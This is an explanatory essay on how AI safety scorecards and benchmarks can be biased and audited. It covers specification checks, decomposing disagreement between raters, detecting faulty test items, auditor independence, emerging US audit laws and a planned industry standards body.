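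In an invented comparison, developer A leads developer B by 8 points on refusing harmful requests and by 5 on resisting jailbreaks, but trails by 3 on prompt injection and by 6 on answering harmless requests. If unclear answers count as unsafe instead of safe, A's first two leads shrink to 3 points and 1 point. The auditor considers both rules for unclear answers, equal weights or double weight for harmful requests, and all four tests or any three. The table gives A's lead.

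| Tests used | Unclear = safe, equal weights | Unclear = safe, double weight | Unclear = unsafe, equal weights | Unclear = unsafe, double weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.0 | 2.4 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Without harmful requests | −1.3 | – | −2.7 | – |
| Without jailbreaks | −0.3 | 1.8 | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Without prompt injection | 2.3 | 3.8 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Without harmless requests | 3.3 | 4.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

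(The dashes mark two cells that would repeat their neighbours, since a test can't have double weight once it has gone.)

An auditor could report this as: "A beats B in 10 of 18 specifications (56%). A's median lead is 0.3 points, with a range of −2.7 to 4.5. A wins 7 of 9 specifications if unclear answers count as safe and 3 of 9 if they count as unsafe." The last sentence is the most useful because it identifies the choice readers need to think about, which is how to count unclear answers.

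The specifications overlap heavily, and A's share depends on which ones the auditor lists, so the 56% is not the probability that A is safer. Adding a third option, double weight for harmless requests, creates eight new specifications. A wins only one of them, and its share drops to 11 of 26, or 42%. An auditor can therefore slant this check just as a rater can slant a suite, and should write down the list of specifications before calculating anything.

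To test for chance, the auditor needs each model's result on each item. For every item, the auditor swaps A's and B's results with a probability of one half, then recalculates all the specifications, and repeats this thousands of times. If A often wins as many specifications in the shuffled data as it did in the real data, its lead could easily be luck. The test can't detect bias in the selection of items, because it uses only the items that were selected.

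### Finding out why raters disagree

When two scorecards rank the same developers differently, an auditor can work out where the difference comes from. The best model for this is a study of environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which investors use to judge how responsibly companies behave. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major ESG raters and found that the correlations between their ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71.

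They sorted the raters' indicators into a common set of categories and split the disagreement into three parts:

- **Scope**, where one rater covers a category that another leaves out, accounted for 38%.
- **Measurement**, where raters cover the same category but score it differently, accounted for 56%.
- **Weight**, where raters disagree about how much a category matters, accounted for 6%.

An auditor could apply the same method to AI scorecards. Suppose one rater gives developer A a lead over developer B of 8 points on refusals and 4 on prompt injection, for an average of 6. A second rater, also using equal weights, has A ahead by 2 on refusals but B ahead by 2 on prompt injection and by 12 on bias, so B leads by an average of 4. The raters are 10 points apart. Only the second rater covers bias, and removing it reduces that rater's average to zero and the disagreement to 6 points. Scope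 therefore explains 4 points of the disagreement, and measurement explains the other 6. If the weights also differed, the size of each part could depend on the order in which the auditor adjusted for the differences, so the auditor would need to try more than one order.

If AI scorecards resemble ESG ratings, checks that change only the weights would miss nearly all of the disagreement between them, but it isn't clear that the two are alike. ESG raters all try to cover roughly the same broad subject, whereas the Future of Life Institute grades companies' policies and Artificial Analysis tests refusals, so differences in scope might explain more of the disagreement between AI scorecards. The method also needs categories that at least two raters cover.

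Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a rater's overall opinion of a company influenced its scores in separate categories. This could easily happen on a scorecard where the same expert grades a company in several domains. The effect would be smaller if a different reviewer graded each domain without seeing the others' grades.

### Auditing the items

Some measurement differences come from faulty items, and an auditor who has the published responses can look for these items. Reading thousands of items is slow, so *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics to decide which ones to read first. If a benchmark measures a single quality, models that pass the other items should be more likely to pass each item. An item is therefore suspicious if models that do well on the rest tend to fail it and models that do badly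 tend to pass it. The team calculated how closely the results on each item agreed with the results on the others, and gave experts the 50 most suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks. On the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had real faults.

One of the nine was the safety benchmark AIR-Bench. One of its items is a request, in thick Australian slang, for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird" who runs a technology company. The item is supposed to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype. Models that failed to interpret "bird" as slang for a woman wrote about actual birds and scored better, so the item rewarded misunderstanding the request.

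The method needs results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes. A scorecard with nine companies doesn't have enough, so the auditor would have to collect results from other models as well. (They had 41 for AIR-Bench.)

The method's assumption may also not hold for safety benchmarks. If models that do well on harmful prompts tend to do badly on harmless ones, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on *FORTRESS*, the statistics would flag most of the harmless prompts in a pool of mostly harmful ones, even though nothing is wrong with them. Automatically deleting the flagged prompts would remove the items on which the leading developer does badly. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that items measuring different skills can produce such negative correlations, and they use the statistics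 only to choose which items an expert should read.

Correcting a benchmark can change a ranking dramatically. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from bottom before a revision and second afterwards. Truong and colleagues say that about 5% of the problems were invalid, though the annotations they used mark 88 of 997, which is nearly 9%. Leading models get almost everything on GSM8K right, so a few bad items can move a model many places. (Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) turned the 5% of problems into one in twenty benchmarks, a much more alarming claim.)

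Many faults are in the grading, such as software that rejected "$7.00" when the answer was "$7". When people checked the first 100 GSM8K problems, they found about 30 invalid, 28 of them because of grading faults. A language model asked to review the same problems identified faulty ones with 98% precision, which suggests that an auditor could do much of this work cheaply. However, mathematics problems have right answers, while people may disagree about whether a safety item is faulty, and a judge model might share the developer's view of it.

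Removing faulty items from a benchmark can bias a comparison even if every removed item really is faulty. In the earlier benchmark of 1,000 harmful requests, A fails 60 and B fails 50. Suppose that 30% of the items are faulty, spread evenly. An honest auditor checks every item and removes 300. A then fails 42 of the remaining 700 and B fails 35, so A is still 1 percentage point worse. Someone working for A checks only the 60 items that A failed and removes the 18 faulty ones. Of the remaining 982, A fails 42 and B fails 44, which puts A slightly ahead because nobody looked for faults among the items A had passed.

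An honest removal of test items applies one written standard to all items, or to a sample chosen without regard to which models failed them. The reviewers shouldn't know how each model did. Publishing the deleted items with reasons, along with the scores before and after, lets outsiders check whether the deletions favor some models. According to Stanford HAI, most benchmark makers agree that they need more reliable measurements, but many are reluctant to commit to maintaining their benchmarks.

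### Secret items and open items

Anyone can audit public test items, but developers can also train on them. Keeping the items secret is the best defence because it stops developers from training on them directly, but readers then have to trust the rater. Gray Swan's 17 private benchmarks, for instance, could contain faults like those in AIR-Bench without any outsider noticing.

One partial solution is to publish which models passed which numbered items while keeping the text secret. This is enough for the statistical method, and an outside reviewer could then read the items it flags under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer could also read a random sample. Finding no faults in a sample of 60 items would be good evidence that the fault rate is below about 5%.

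A rater can also publish a digital fingerprint of the secret items before testing and release the text once the benchmark retires. If the fingerprint of the released text matches the published one, the rater didn't swap items after seeing the results. A match doesn't show whether the items were a fair choice.

Splitting a benchmark into public and secret halves helps test whether a developer has trained on the public items, because a developer that has should score higher on them than on the secret ones. The comparison is fair only if the split is random, and it is not very sensitive. With 500 items in each half and two developers' models that differ on about 7% of items, the gap between their scores could easily change by 3 points from one half to the other by chance.

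### Reporting and independence

Readers can't make any of these checks if the rater publishes only a final grade. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) describes a review of 445 benchmarks, in which only 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. About half of the benchmarks tried to measure abstract ideas, such as reasoning or harmlessness, without defining them clearly. Both practices are easy to improve. In the example of 1,000 harmful requests, A's failure rate is 1 percentage point higher than B's, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 2.6. Publishing the interval would show readers, without further testing, that the two models might be equally good.

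Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, built a system that gathers published results into a standard record and flags what is missing. It traces each score to a particular benchmark, subset and scoring rule, so a reader can tell whether two results with the same name measure the same thing. The team applied it to more than 100,000 results for 5,816 models:

- 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic detail that someone would need to reproduce the result.
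- Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of pairs of model and benchmark, which leaves very little for an auditor to cross-check.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

Evaluation Cards make selective comparison easier to notice, since a reader can see which benchmarks a developer's rivals reported but the developer did not. But the cards depend on published material, so a test that a developer ran and never mentioned does not appear in them. Reuel and colleagues leave it to preregistration systems to cover decisions made before a test, such as commitments about how to run it.

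Finding unpublished tests requires access to a developer's internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit. Auditors rely more on what the company gives them at the lower levels, and at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so the paper recommends the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level a company could still hide an embarrassing result, though at greater risk.

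The same paper has detailed proposals for keeping auditors independent. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. The proposal most relevant to selection bias would let auditors set their own measures and criteria instead of checking those the company had picked. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or models, such as METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI, so they may benefit if audits become common, though the proposals would also restrict such organisations.

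Brundage and colleagues would also give companies a structured chance to correct factual errors before publication, without undue influence over the conclusions. A right of reply could have caught small mistakes like the C+ for OpenAI in the Future of Life Institute's text. It could also introduce bias, because a well-staffed company will find more of the errors that hurt it and won't report those that help it. Publishing the replies and checking every company's results to the same standard would limit this bias.

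In a more ambitious approach, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration, opponents design the comparison together. They agree on the claim, the tests and the settings before either side sees a result. This can work even if each side picks the tests that favor it. In the twenty-benchmark example, A's supporters would nominate five tests with an expected gap of 11.7 points, and B's would nominate five with an expected gap of −7.7. The average over all ten is 2 points, which is the true average. The two biases cancel because both sides know the results equally well and the gaps are spread evenly around the average. If one developer had run far more tests than the other, it would choose more favorable tests and come out ahead.

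The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI was a step toward joint design, but each company ran its own tests on the other's models. They would have come closer by pooling their tests and running all of them on both companies' models.

### What audit rules require

American states have begun to require audits, but the rules focus more on auditors and compliance than on test selection. Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's survey of the new state laws. A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what the law requires, so a developer could pass it and still advertise a safety comparison based on its five best benchmarks.

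California's AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. A companion law, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess models for safety and risk. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations in November 2026 that go further. The state would set baseline standards, taking that important choice away from developers, and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout a model's development. The state would then be the rater, and its choice of tests would need the same checks.

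At the federal level, the companies have more control. Those that signed the White House accord agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If each company can choose its own auditor, it can shop around, which Brundage and colleagues want to prevent.

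Some developers have proposed the rules or measures themselves. Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill under which outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review developers and their models. The bill would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to decide when a developer must show stronger safeguards. Perplexity depends on the test text, which someone would also have to choose.

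### A standards body run by the companies it covers

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body of their own, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to set common standards. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the companies were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

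The standards authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers have not been settled. FINRA itself answers to a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had also wanted federal oversight, until a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration.

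The safety authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may launch would make several of the choices that can bias a comparison. It would set benchmarks for the companies' existing public safety commitments, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), and criteria for which models need assessment, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round, and some people in the industry fear that the authority could become a barrier to competitors. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

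There are practical reasons to involve the companies. They know their models better than anyone else, and ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders doubt CAISI has the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models. The working group has not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Its possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, though the organisers had not yet contacted everyone on their list.

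Three rivals designing tests together, as in the example of joint design, might stop one another from choosing tests that favor a single company. None of them would want a suite that made the other two look better. But all three would gain from tests on which closed models with well-funded filters do well, and none would have a reason to object on behalf of Mistral or DeepSeek. The scorecard could therefore compare the three founders fairly with one another but overstate their lead over other developers. Letting outside developers and critics nominate tests, and drawing the final suite at random from a public pool, would address much of this bias without excluding the companies' own experts.
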